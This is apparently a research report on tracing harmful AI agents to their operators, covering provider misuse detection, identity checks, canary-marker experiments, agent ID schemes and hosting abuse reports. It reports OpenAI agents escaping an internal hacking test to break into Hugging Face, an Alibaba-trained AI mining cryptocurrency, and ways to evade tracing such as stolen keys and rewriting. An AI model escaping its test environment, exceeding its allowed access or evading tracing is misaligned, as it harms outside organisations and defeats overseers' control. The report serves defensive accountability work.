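A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The sites would have looked unrelated to readers, and only a model provider was likely to see that a single account was behind them. Anthropic traced the sites to that account and removed it before the network had attracted much of an audience. Its investigators say they can catch such campaigns while someone is still building them, but lose sight of the material after publication and then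 have to rely on public sources.

In another case, Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from the investigators INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. By then, a local radio station was already broadcasting the operation's material every day.

The table compares the operations for which Anthropic or an outside investigator has described the discovery.

| Operation | Who noticed first | What had happened before the provider acted |
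|---|---|---|
| Extortion using Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic, apparently through manual searching | Data theft affecting up to 17 or more organisations within a month; ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 |
| Attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure, 2025 | Anthropic, through manual searching | Nine months of activity; probable break-ins at major telecoms companies |
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic, from sustained activity | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins, some possibly during the ten-day investigation |
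| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Gambit Security | Nine agencies breached; about 195 million taxpayer records exposed |
| Influence campaign in the Central African Republic | INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts on a radio station |

OpenAI and Google describe a similar range of offenders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has case studies of romance scams, covert influence campaigns and an operation linked to China. OpenAI explains in the accompanying article, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages. Google's threat researchers found government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using its Gemini models in late 2025, according to FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission*. They also described malware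 that, while running, contacts an AI provider and has a model write part of its code.

Providers choose which of these cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that its September selection covers the most notable and novel activity it found rather than typical misuse. Because the reports leave out whatever the companies missed, they make detection look better than it is. They also leave out most of the routine bans that ended a scam on its first day, so intervention looks later than it usually is. Anthropic studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it picked the ones with enough detail to analyse, so this sample can't be used to calculate a detection rate either.

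The published cases also involve people who meant to do harm. Spies and extortionists make recognisable requests, such as asking a model for code that evades antivirus software. The operators of MJ Rathbun and the DN42 agent gave ordinary instructions and did little to monitor the results. Agents like theirs produce far fewer of the signals that classifiers built from the criminal cases can detect.

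### Identity checks and rules for agent software

A provider needs a customer's real identity to tell the police who was behind a banned account, or to recognise the same person next time. OpenAI requires a phone number before a customer creates their first API key, but not for later ones, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*.

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from customers who want its most advanced models. Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which should slow down a banned operator trying to start again. But in the OpenAI forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer who had failed verification learned that the organisation could keep using existing models.

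The strictest rules apply to people who want a model to refuse less. OpenAI has a programme for security professionals called Daybreak, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and physical security keys among the conditions for individuals. OpenAI has reason to be careful because, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

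Anthropic began asking some customers for a passport or similar document and a live selfie in April 2026. At first the policy covered subscribers to its consumer plans but not API customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's current help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, also describes checks on organisations, which must give a legal name, an address and a registration number. An outside firm, Persona, holds the documents, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to.

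Anthropic runs these checks for certain capabilities or as part of routine safety measures. Many people who run an agent with an API key may never face one, although the police could still investigate the account's payment method.

Determined criminals can also get past the checks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking actor who sent victims to a fake verification site. The site passed everything they entered to a real identity check. The victims completed the check with their own documents, and the actor took over the verified session. The actor had also automated opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity step. These methods worked against other companies' checks, but a model provider's check relies on the same kinds of evidence.

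Providers have also restricted outside agent software, mainly for commercial reasons. Anthropic's monthly subscriptions allow heavy use at a fixed price, so they are attractive for running agents. According to the certification firm AI CERTs, Anthropic blocked outside programs that had been posing as its own software, partly because it could not diagnose problems in their traffic. It suspended some legitimate accounts by mistake and had to restore them.

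The rules were still causing confusion in February 2026, when an Anthropic employee explained that customers could experiment with the company's agent-building kit on a subscription but should use an API key for a business. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the employee said enforcement was aimed at people who resell access. Rules like these can make an OpenClaw operator switch from a subscription to an API key, but they don't prevent the agent from running, and they apply regardless of what it does.

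### Ways around the providers

Operators who divide work among several providers can keep any one of them from seeing enough to act. The espionage group hid its purpose from a single provider by splitting the work into small jobs, and spreading the jobs across several companies hides even more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of offenders who appeared to use several models. One was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between providers and said that, as a result, no single company could see everything the agent did.

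Stolen API keys are a more serious problem, because they make the provider's records point to the wrong person. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public files for exposed keys, tested them and switched among them, so its requests blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets. Separately, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

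A provider can cancel a stolen API key, but this also cuts off the customer who owns it, and a thief who has other keys switches to another. OpenClaw operators may be the thieves or the victims. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw agents among the methods that criminals now use to break into systems. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that tricks the agent into following hostile instructions.

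Resellers also make it harder for providers to identify operators. Some buy stolen keys in bulk and sell cheap access to the models, replacing each key when it stops working. The provider sees the key's owner and perhaps the reseller's servers, but not the operator using the model. Resellers can also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic log-ins.

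An operator can avoid model providers entirely by running an open-weight model on rented graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching providers' logs for a marker planted in text that an agent reads, but it excludes agents run this way because there are no provider logs to search. An operator who instead pays a company such as Fireworks AI to run an open-weight model still has a provider, which receives the agent's requests just as Anthropic or OpenAI would.

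Running a large model privately is expensive for an individual. The agent's own server may cost $5 a month, but the biggest open-weight models need a server with about eight high-end processors. Assuming each processor rents for roughly $2 to $4 an hour, that server would cost between $11,500 and $23,000 for a month of continuous use. A smaller model that fits on one processor would cost about $1,400 to $2,900. Renting for a few hours at a time reduces either bill, but it is badly suited to an agent that wakes every half-hour.

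Chocron and colleagues argue that cost, convenience and the quality of the best models keep even malicious operators with commercial providers, and the espionage and Mexican cases support this. But the advantage in quality may not last for every kind of harm. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. That gap matters to someone trying to break into a well-defended network, but much less to someone who wants to harass a stranger. The commercial models of February 2026 could already write a damaging blog post, and open-weight models have probably caught up with them since.

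## Experiments on tracing an agent to its operator's account

Someone harmed by an agent can usually describe what it did and when, and a model provider can usually tell which account sent which request. But the victim doesn't know which provider to ask, and a provider that receives a complaint can't quickly find the right session (one continuous run of exchanges between an agent and its model) among all those active at the time. Chocron and colleagues designed their search for planted markers to link the victim's report to the provider's account records, and tested it in a series of experiments. Other schemes would have agents identify themselves in advance.

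Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers leave the same scattered evidence, which investigators can already follow through server logs, payment records and court orders. But each incident needs its own investigation across several companies. Police may do this for a major break-in, but probably not for a nasty blog post.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline of the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents, or even whether that model was commercial or open-weight. It therefore didn't know whether there was a provider to complain to.

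The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they had escaped an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI staff began investigating an alert about unusual activity inside the company's systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face then reported that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Hugging Face therefore had a clue, but the companies established the connection only by comparing their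 findings, a week after the attack ended.

These agents were easier to trace than a private operator's because they belonged to a laboratory. OpenAI was already investigating because they had attacked its own computers, which a customer's agent would rarely do. OpenAI also controlled the machines they ran on. If a customer's agent had carried out the same attack from a rented server, its model provider would have had only a log of requests, and perhaps no reason to read it.

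### The canary protocol

The method tested by Chocron and colleagues relies on canaries, which are markers placed in content that an agent will read. An authority, such as the police, a website's abuse team or a host, acts on the victim's behalf. This keeps providers from having to deal with requests from every victim. It should also make it harder for someone with a grudge to use the system to unmask a stranger. The protocol has five steps:

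1. The authority draws up a list of possible markers that would look natural in the situation, then secretly picks one or more at random.
2. It places them where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, such as a page that the agent keeps revisiting.
3. It records when the agent read the markers, using the time of the message or a trigger attached to the page or file.
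4. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to every participating provider. Each provider searches its own logs, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.
5. The provider reviews a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or give the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

If the authority guesses wrongly about where the agent will go, the agent never reads the markers and the search misses it. A wrong guess doesn't make an innocent customer more likely to match.

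The protocol could probably have been used in two of the three main cases described earlier. MJ Rathbun read comments on GitHub, so a Matplotlib maintainer could have included an invented reference code in a reply. The DN42 participants sent the agent in their case to a page of random words, and a line from that page could have served as a marker. But the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list never communicated with the agent, so they had no chance to give it a marker.

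#### Exact text and meaning

The simplest marker is a distinctive piece of text. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to customer support. Any passage works if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the time window.

This suggests that a provider could sometimes trace an agent without anyone planting a marker. If MJ Rathbun wrote the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the provider could have found the session by searching for one sentence of the attack, as long as it still had the log.

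However, a marker on a public page may also appear in innocent people's sessions, because anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise the page sends the same text to a provider. The reviewer would then have to check which session later posted under the agent's name.

Exact text can also disappear during ordinary processing. For example, speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, or an agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space. An operator trying to avoid being traced can remove the text.

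Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers of meaning, which are properties of the content such as a caller's emotional state, a habit of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page. These markers can survive rewording, and the provider looks for them with a classifier. The researchers try to choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't tell when a caller is upset will be worse at manipulating that caller.

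A single property, such as the caller being upset, is too common to identify anyone. The authority therefore plants several (*k*), and the provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least *m* of them. The conversation experiment used a list of 30 properties, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. An operator can know the full list without knowing which five the authority chose.

### Results for conversations, web pages and hacking

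Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. In the conversation and hacking experiments, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted. On web pages, success depended mainly on whether the code reached the model. The best-placed visible markers reached it more than 60% of the time even when another AI model had first extracted the page's content.

The experiments on meaning used three kinds of material:

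- **Conversations.** A small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, generated 200,000 twelve-message conversations about everyday requests. Another model then rewrote one of the user's messages for each marker.
- **Web pages.** The markers went into 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
- **Hacking.** An agent running on another small Qwen model attempted fifteen purpose-built challenges, in which it had to exploit a flaw in a website to find a hidden code. The markers were in the pages that it attacked.

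The table shows the results with five markers. In general rewriting, the operator had all incoming text reworded without knowing the list of possible markers. In targeted rewriting, the operator knew the list but not which five the authority had chosen.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers needed for a match | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Marked sessions found, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
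| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Marked sessions found after general rewriting | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Marked sessions found after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |

The recovery rates without evasion are similar, but the false-positive rates are very different. The provider can lower false-positive rates by requiring more markers, but it will then miss more agents. On web pages, requiring all five markers cut the false-positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0% and the recovery rate from 96.9% to 86.3%.

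Targeted rewriting disrupted tracing most in conversations. Chocron and colleagues explain that a web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, while a short conversation may show a property only once. This weakness is serious because scams and harassment happen largely in conversation.

More markers seem to help against evasion. In a separate test with nine markers per conversation, targeted rewriting reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. The provider was probably accepting three or fewer markers as a match, because requiring four of nine lowered recovery to 99.4% even without evasion. That rule would wrongly match more innocent conversations than requiring three of five.

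Rewriting also damaged the agent's work. In the nine-marker test, it more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In the hacking experiment, the agent succeeded in 46% of its attempts on unmarked pages. With six markers it succeeded in 39% without rewriting and 17% with it. With seven markers it succeeded in 31% without rewriting and 9% with it.

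Chocron and colleagues measured these losses with more than five markers, so their results don't show how much performance an operator would give up to reduce recovery to 19%. How much the loss matters would also depend on the agent's purpose. An agent that books flights is of little use if it loses a quarter of the numbers it reads, but an agent that sends insults could probably still do so.

The false-positive rates are less certain than they appear in the table. The rate for hacking sessions comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones they were compared with, so some of the detectors' success may have come from having more text to search for the properties.

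Real logs would probably be harder to search than the synthetic conversations in the experiments, in which no provider took part. OpenClaw can send a provider about 100,000 tokens in a single run, far more than a twelve-message conversation. A session that long is likely to contain more of the properties by chance, though this isn't a problem for exact codes.

### How many innocent customers would match

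Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches when a provider searches a large number of sessions. Suppose the time window contains 10,000 innocent sessions and one from the harmful agent. At the 1.5% false-positive rate for conversations, the search would match about 150 innocent sessions and have a 96% chance of matching the agent's. Any given match would have less than a 1% chance of being the agent's.

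The same search would match about 360 innocent sessions at the rate for hacking and about 1,060 at the rate for web pages. A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions to search. Chocron and colleagues mention millions running at once, and a million sessions would produce 15,000 false matches at the 1.5% rate.

Chocron and colleagues got considerably fewer false matches with a stricter rule that required six of nine markers in a conversation. Only 0.20% of unmarked conversations matched, and the rule still found 79% of the marked ones. An operator could try to escape detection by discarding every conversation that might be marked, but would also have had to discard 84% of the ordinary ones.

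The provider could then narrow the list by having someone read the matching conversations. A reviewer who knows what the victim wrote to the agent should often recognise the right conversation quickly, but might have to open 150 strangers' conversations to find it, which is a substantial intrusion for a single complaint. Automatically searching the matches for the affected website's name would reduce this number. Suspending every matching account without a review would cut off about 150 innocent customers to stop one agent.

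#### Marking the agent twice

The authority could also mark the agent again with a new random set of properties, and the provider could look for accounts that matched both times. If the two results were independent, only about 1.5% of the 150 innocent matches, or about two accounts, would match again. The agent would have a 93% chance of matching both times. A third marking would probably leave no innocent customers among the matches.

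The results may not be independent, though, because some innocent sessions could match almost any set of markers. A company's customer-service agent, for example, might deal with upset, impatient and confused people all day and be active during every search.

The hacking results suggest this is a real problem. Chocron and colleagues report that the average unmarked session triggered 6.3 of the 28 property detectors, or about 22%. If the properties occurred independently at that rate, an unmarked session would contain all seven of a secret set about 0.003% of the time. The measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times as high. With only 150 sessions, this is a rough estimate, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. A few sessions probably contained nearly all 28 properties.

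Those sessions would tend to match the second time too. If they made up a fifth of the 150 innocent matches, about 30 would remain after the second search and nearly as many after the third.

In one test, Chocron and colleagues searched conversations for the wrong secret set of markers. When they required five of the nine markers to match, 1.9% of conversations did. This suggests that the first set of markers rarely interferes with a search for the second. The test doesn't show how often the same innocent session would match twice. Measuring that would require repeated searches of a provider's real traffic.

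An exact code would be a better second marker if the agent's operator isn't removing such codes, because an innocent session is very unlikely to contain one by chance. Either kind of second marker works only if the agent is still active and still using the same provider. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated among several providers.

### What a canary search needs from providers

A canary search requires the model providers to cooperate, but the operator doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it. The authority usually won't know which company runs the agent's model, so it has to ask all the likely ones. If one provider declines to search, its customers remain untraceable by this method. The providers also need logs that go back far enough, and they have to accept search requests from outsiders, which their ordinary abuse detection doesn't require.

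A successful search finds an account, which may not be the operator's. If it belongs to an intermediary such as OpenRouter, the intermediary would have to search its own records too. If the operator is using a stolen API key, the search would at least alert the key's owner to the theft.

Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model's developer builds into its output, shows at best which model wrote a text. A great many accounts may use the same model, so watermarks can't replace the search for the operator's account.

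### Identifying agents in advance

Much of this searching would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves to every website. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital credential that a user would issue to an agent. The credential would contain a description of the agent, its permissions and information about the user. Websites could check the credential's cryptographic signature to confirm that it was genuine.

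Standards for tracing agents to their operators are still at an early stage. A March 2026 draft on the website of the IETF (2026), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, describes how agents could prove their identity using existing log-in standards. When an agent acts for a person, the services it uses would consider that person's identity when deciding what to allow, and would record it in their audit trails. If a victim complained to such a service, the service could then trace the agent to its operator without anyone searching a model provider's logs.

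Some agents already sign their requests to websites. In a system called Web Bot Auth, the sender signs parts of each request and the website checks the signature against a published key, according to Agent Community. A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever controls the key, but not who that person is unless somebody has checked their identity.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, does some of this checking. Lee's *The age of agents* describes a programme in which the company vets bots that are open about who they are and what they do. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* says that its directory also tracks bots that behave badly, and that bots that abuse the company's trust lose their verified status.

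Agent Community supports the signatures but objects that joining the trusted list requires applying to Cloudflare, which gives one company a lot of control. The process is also a poor fit for a hobbyist with one OpenClaw agent, who may be honest and still not bother to apply.

#### Cloudflare's hashed user ID

Signatures alone don't help a website much when thousands of people use the same agent service. If one user misbehaves, the site may be able to identify only the service. Blocking the service could also shut out honest users, such as those in Cloudflare's example who just want to order pizza.

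Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, argues that a website should be able to hold a person who visits through an agent as accountable as one who visits directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare's customers can now act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

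When someone logs in to a website, Cloudflare turns the username into a hashed user ID, a code that stays the same on later visits but doesn't openly show the name. Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection* explains that the site can use the code in its security rules, and that the feature is in early access for large business customers. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard that helps a site's staff use these codes to investigate abusive accounts.

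The code identifies an account on one website, not the person or the model account behind the agent. Cloudflare generates a separate code for each domain. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents two affected sites from comparing codes to learn that they are dealing with the same person.

A hashed user ID would have added little in the MJ Rathbun case, because GitHub already knew which account was posting and could have blocked it. The missing information was who had set up the agent. Cloudflare's November post is mainly about services that companies run for many users, such as Meta's Muse, and Rijo notes that the post treats local agents such as OpenClaw separately.

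Cloudflare is forming a coalition to develop open standards that would let an agent prove its identity and whom it works for. The company plans to take the work to the IETF, but it hasn't named the coalition's members, according to Rijo.

Cloudflare is also working with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge on anonymous tokens, which are designed to avoid identifying people. A website could issue tokens to users it already knows, and other sites could then accept them as evidence that a visitor is trustworthy (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). This could keep some abusive agents out, but a victim couldn't use a token to find an agent's operator.

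#### Operators who don't cooperate

The schemes differ most in what happens when an operator refuses to take part.

| Scheme | Who must cooperate | What it identifies | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | An authority that can get text to the agent; the agent's model provider | An account with the provider | Still works, but evasion can reduce recovery sharply; finds nothing if the operator runs the model privately |
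| Agent ID | The operator; the websites that check the ID | The person who authorised the agent | The agent has no ID, and websites can refuse it |
| Signed requests | Whoever runs the agent; the website or a company such as Cloudflare | The holder of the signing key | The requests are unsigned, and websites can block them |
| Hashed user ID | The website; Cloudflare | An account on that website | Still works if the agent logs in, but a new account gets a new code |

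Agent IDs and signatures put pressure on operators only if websites turn away agents without them. Some companies go further and refuse agents altogether. In November 2026, United Airlines announced it would block AI agents from managing customers' bookings, and Bank of America warned customers never to give agents their passwords (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*). But banks and airlines are finding it hard to tell customers from their agents, so a ban will miss some agents that don't identify themselves.

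A small website has more to lose from turning visitors away, and an open-source project may want contributions from strangers. Requiring signed IDs also would not protect someone from an agent that publishes on its own site, as the agent MJ Rathbun did.

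## What hosting companies can see, and what happens to abuse reports

An agent that publishes on its own site still needs a server, and if that server is rented, the hosting company can switch it off. But the company sees little of what the agent does, so it usually relies on complaints from other people.

### What a host sees without opening the machine

A hosting company knows when a customer created a server, how hard its processor is working, how much data it sends and receives, which IP addresses it sends data to, and how much the customer owes. Some kinds of abuse are obvious from these records alone. A server that contacts thousands of addresses in a row is probably scanning them for weaknesses, and one that sends a flood of packets to a single address is probably attacking it.

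Even a host with little interest in policing its customers may act on such signs. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analysed the internal records of a Dutch host with a reputation for tolerating abuse. The company's monitoring detected customers launching denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. The company stepped in because the attacks slowed other customers' connections. In one case, it limited the speed of the attacking server's connection.

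An AI agent rarely produces a pattern like this. It calls its model over HTTPS, the encryption that nearly all websites use, so the host sees only the size and timing of each exchange and its destination, usually including a domain name such as the one for Anthropic's API. A translation tool, a shop's chatbot and an agent that is harassing someone can all leave the same record. OpenClaw wakes up every half hour, but backups and many other routine server jobs also run at regular intervals.

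A host could sometimes work out that a customer is running OpenClaw. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* says the company's security software detects the program when a machine looks up the address openclaw.ai. CrowdStrike sees this from inside its customers' machines, but a host that runs the look-up service for its servers could see the same requests. The host would learn only that the customer uses a popular, legal program.

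According to a reader's comment under a Krebs on Security article, an AI that Alibaba was training connected to the outside internet and tried to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba is also a cloud host, and its cloud security team reportedly caught the AI by detecting those connections. But Alibaba knew what its own training servers were supposed to do, and a host doesn't know that about a stranger's $5 server.

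Hosts control the physical machine, so they can usually copy a virtual server's disk or memory, though their contracts and privacy law discourage this. Confidential computing, which several large clouds sell, blocks much of this access. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host doesn't have, and the customer can check remotely that the protection is working. An operator can therefore keep an agent's instructions and API keys from the host even while the agent is running. The host can still see the traffic and the bill, and can turn the server off.

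### Counting exposed OpenClaw servers

Outsiders can find some agents by scanning the internet. OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page for managing the agent. By default, only programs on the same machine can open it, but many operators expose it to the whole internet so that they can reach their agent from anywhere. A scanner that requests a page from every public address can then recognise the panel, for example by its title.

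Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 such panels on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search covered the titles "Moltbot Control" and "Clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control", so it missed installations under the project's new name. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, searched for all three titles and found about 17,500.

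The security firm Bitsight counted more than 30,000 distinct OpenClaw installations in daily scans between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another firm, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214. SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to Constantinescu (2026), *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

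It is unclear whether the number then rose or fell. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a count of 63,070 from a Censys search on 31 March, and calls this a fall of roughly 53% from SecurityScorecard's peak. But the two counts come from different firms using different methods. Censys' own figures nearly tripled between January and March, although its search method also changed.

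The March search covered only four ports, the numbered channels on which a program accepts connections, and nearly all the panels it found were on OpenClaw's default port. In February, Hunt.io had found 47% of panels on that port and most of the rest on the two ports that ordinary websites use. If the default port's share was the same in March, the full number would have been about 133,000, and it may not have fallen. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a figure of more than 500,000 for late March. These estimates differ too much for any of them to be a good basis for calculating how often agents cause harm.

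The scans gave more consistent results on where the servers are. Hunt.io looked up the owners of 2,500 addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to hosting and cloud companies. DigitalOcean had 35%, Alibaba 26% and Tencent 12%. In the March search, about half of the panels were at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A handful of companies could therefore warn a large share of these operators. They wouldn't need to scan for the servers themselves, because Shadowserver's *Network Reporting* offers network owners free reports from daily scans of the whole internet.

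However, the scans miss every agent whose panel isn't public. OpenClaw's documentation recommends reaching a remote server through an encrypted tunnel, and Censys notes that many operators reportedly use a similar service from Cloudflare. The counts leave out both kinds of server, along with most home computers. The scans are best at finding operators who are careless about security, while someone who sets up an agent to defraud strangers has good reason to keep the panel private.

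### What happens to one abuse report

Suppose an agent on a rented server fills a small online forum with fake accounts. The forum's owner finds the server's IP address in the site's logs and looks it up in WHOIS, a set of public registers that list who holds each block of addresses and usually an email address for complaints. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries. The staff mentioned WHOIS more often than any other route for complaints.

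An abuse report doesn't always go directly to the company that deals with the customer. Many small hosts rent their machines from larger ones, and one seller of virtual servers told Stivala and colleagues that it owned no IP addresses and received complaints only through its supplier. The supplier could shut off the server, but only the reseller would know who the customer was.

Large hosts have an abuse team that reads complaints, while at a small host this may fall to the person who also answers support requests and fixes the servers. Most of the companies had few formal rules for handling reports and left the decision to whoever was on duty. Several said spam filled their abuse mailboxes. Private individuals rarely complained, and when they did, staff found it hard to tell honest complaints from baseless claims and requests for money. Staff said they cared most about evidence, such as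 log entries.

The type of harm also affects how quickly a host acts. In 2015, M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, published a ranking of abuse types by priority for hosts. Material showing the sexual abuse of children comes first, followed by denial-of-service attacks and botnet control servers. Phishing, malware and password-guessing rank in the middle, spam ranks low, and scanning other people's machines ranks very low. The scan that the agent on DN42 was planning would have ranked near the bottom unless the host treated the resulting flood of traffic as an attack. The attack on Scott Shambaugh and the cancelled gym booking don't fit any of the categories.

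The host then has to check the complaint. This is easy for a phishing page, because the page is on the host's server and an employee can open it. The fake accounts are harder to check because they are on the forum, not on the agent's server. The host may be able to confirm that the server connected to the forum at the times in the complaint, but encryption hides what it sent. A complaint is much more useful to the host if it includes exact times and the forum's log entries.

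If the host accepts the complaint, it usually forwards it to the customer with a deadline. Hetzner has long asked for a reply within 24 hours in its standard notice. Amazon has warned AWS customers in its guidance that it may suspend an account whose owner doesn't answer an abuse notice within 24 hours. These rules apply whether a person or an agent caused the trouble, because the customer is responsible for what the server does. Hosts have little commercial reason to ban agents, since companies such as DigitalOcean and Hostinger advertise to people who want to run OpenClaw.

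Forwarding an abuse report to the customer makes sense when criminals have broken into the customer's website, because the customer is a victim too and wants to fix the problem. But an agent's operator may be the person causing the harm, and the notice then gives them a day to move the agent to another host. If the operator has put an agent in charge of their email, it might read the host's warning and reply before any human sees it.

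If the abuse continues, the host can block part of the service or suspend the server. Almost all the companies that Stivala and colleagues interviewed said they would act on evidence of current malicious activity, such as phishing or spam. They treated security weaknesses differently, and the sellers of virtual servers said their contracts didn't oblige them to look after applications that customers installed. A report of an exposed OpenClaw panel is therefore likely to get less of a response than a report of an attack from the same machine.

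### Experiments on whether reports work

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested abuse reports by sending them about some hacked websites and not others. Volunteers had reported all the sites to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, for spreading malware. Within a day of a detailed report, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% of the sites for which they sent no report. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%.

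Reports that barely described the problem had about as little effect as no report, and a second report from another source didn't help. This fits what hosts told Stivala and colleagues about evidence. It also suggests that one email with good logs would achieve more than many angry emails about an agent.

Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects cleanup. They took 486 web addresses on sites infected by the Asprox botnet and randomly assigned about half to a control group. For the rest, they sent the same report to the host and the site's owner from one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, a Dutch university, or StopBadware. They followed the sites for 16 days. Partway through, the criminals made the infection harder to find, so the table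 gives results for two periods. The number of days is the median among the cleaned sites.

| Sender | Clean after 16 days, first period | Clean after 16 days, second period |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% (14 days) | 26% (8 days) |
| Individual | 70% (4 days) | 49% (2.5 days) |
| University | 65% (4 days) | 44% (3 days) |
| StopBadware | 81% (2 days) | 48% (1.5 days) |

Reports clearly helped, but Çetin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the senders. The groups in the first period had only 17 to 23 sites each, too few to rule out an advantage for StopBadware. In the second period, the groups were about three times as large and the results were almost the same for every sender. This is encouraging for people harmed by agents, since most of them would be writing as unknown individuals.

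A later experiment, described in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), supports the same conclusion. In December 2022, some hosts received reports about PDF files that lure people to malicious websites. Over the following 30 days, they removed significantly more of the files than hosts in a control group did.

In all three experiments, the harmful files were still on a server when the report arrived. The host or the site's owner could find and delete them, and an honest owner had no reason to object. An agent may have finished doing harm by the time anyone reports it, and its operator may want it to keep running. Reports about agents could well get a worse response, but nobody appears to have tested this.

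#### How much an agent can do in the meantime

Even successful abuse reports are slow compared with how quickly an agent can act. In the experiment by Çetin and colleagues, the median cleanup time for sites that were cleaned after a report was 1.5 to 4 days. OpenClaw's default setting would wake an agent 72 to 192 times in that period. The DN42 agent ran up its bill in about a day, and MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh and apologised within 59 hours.

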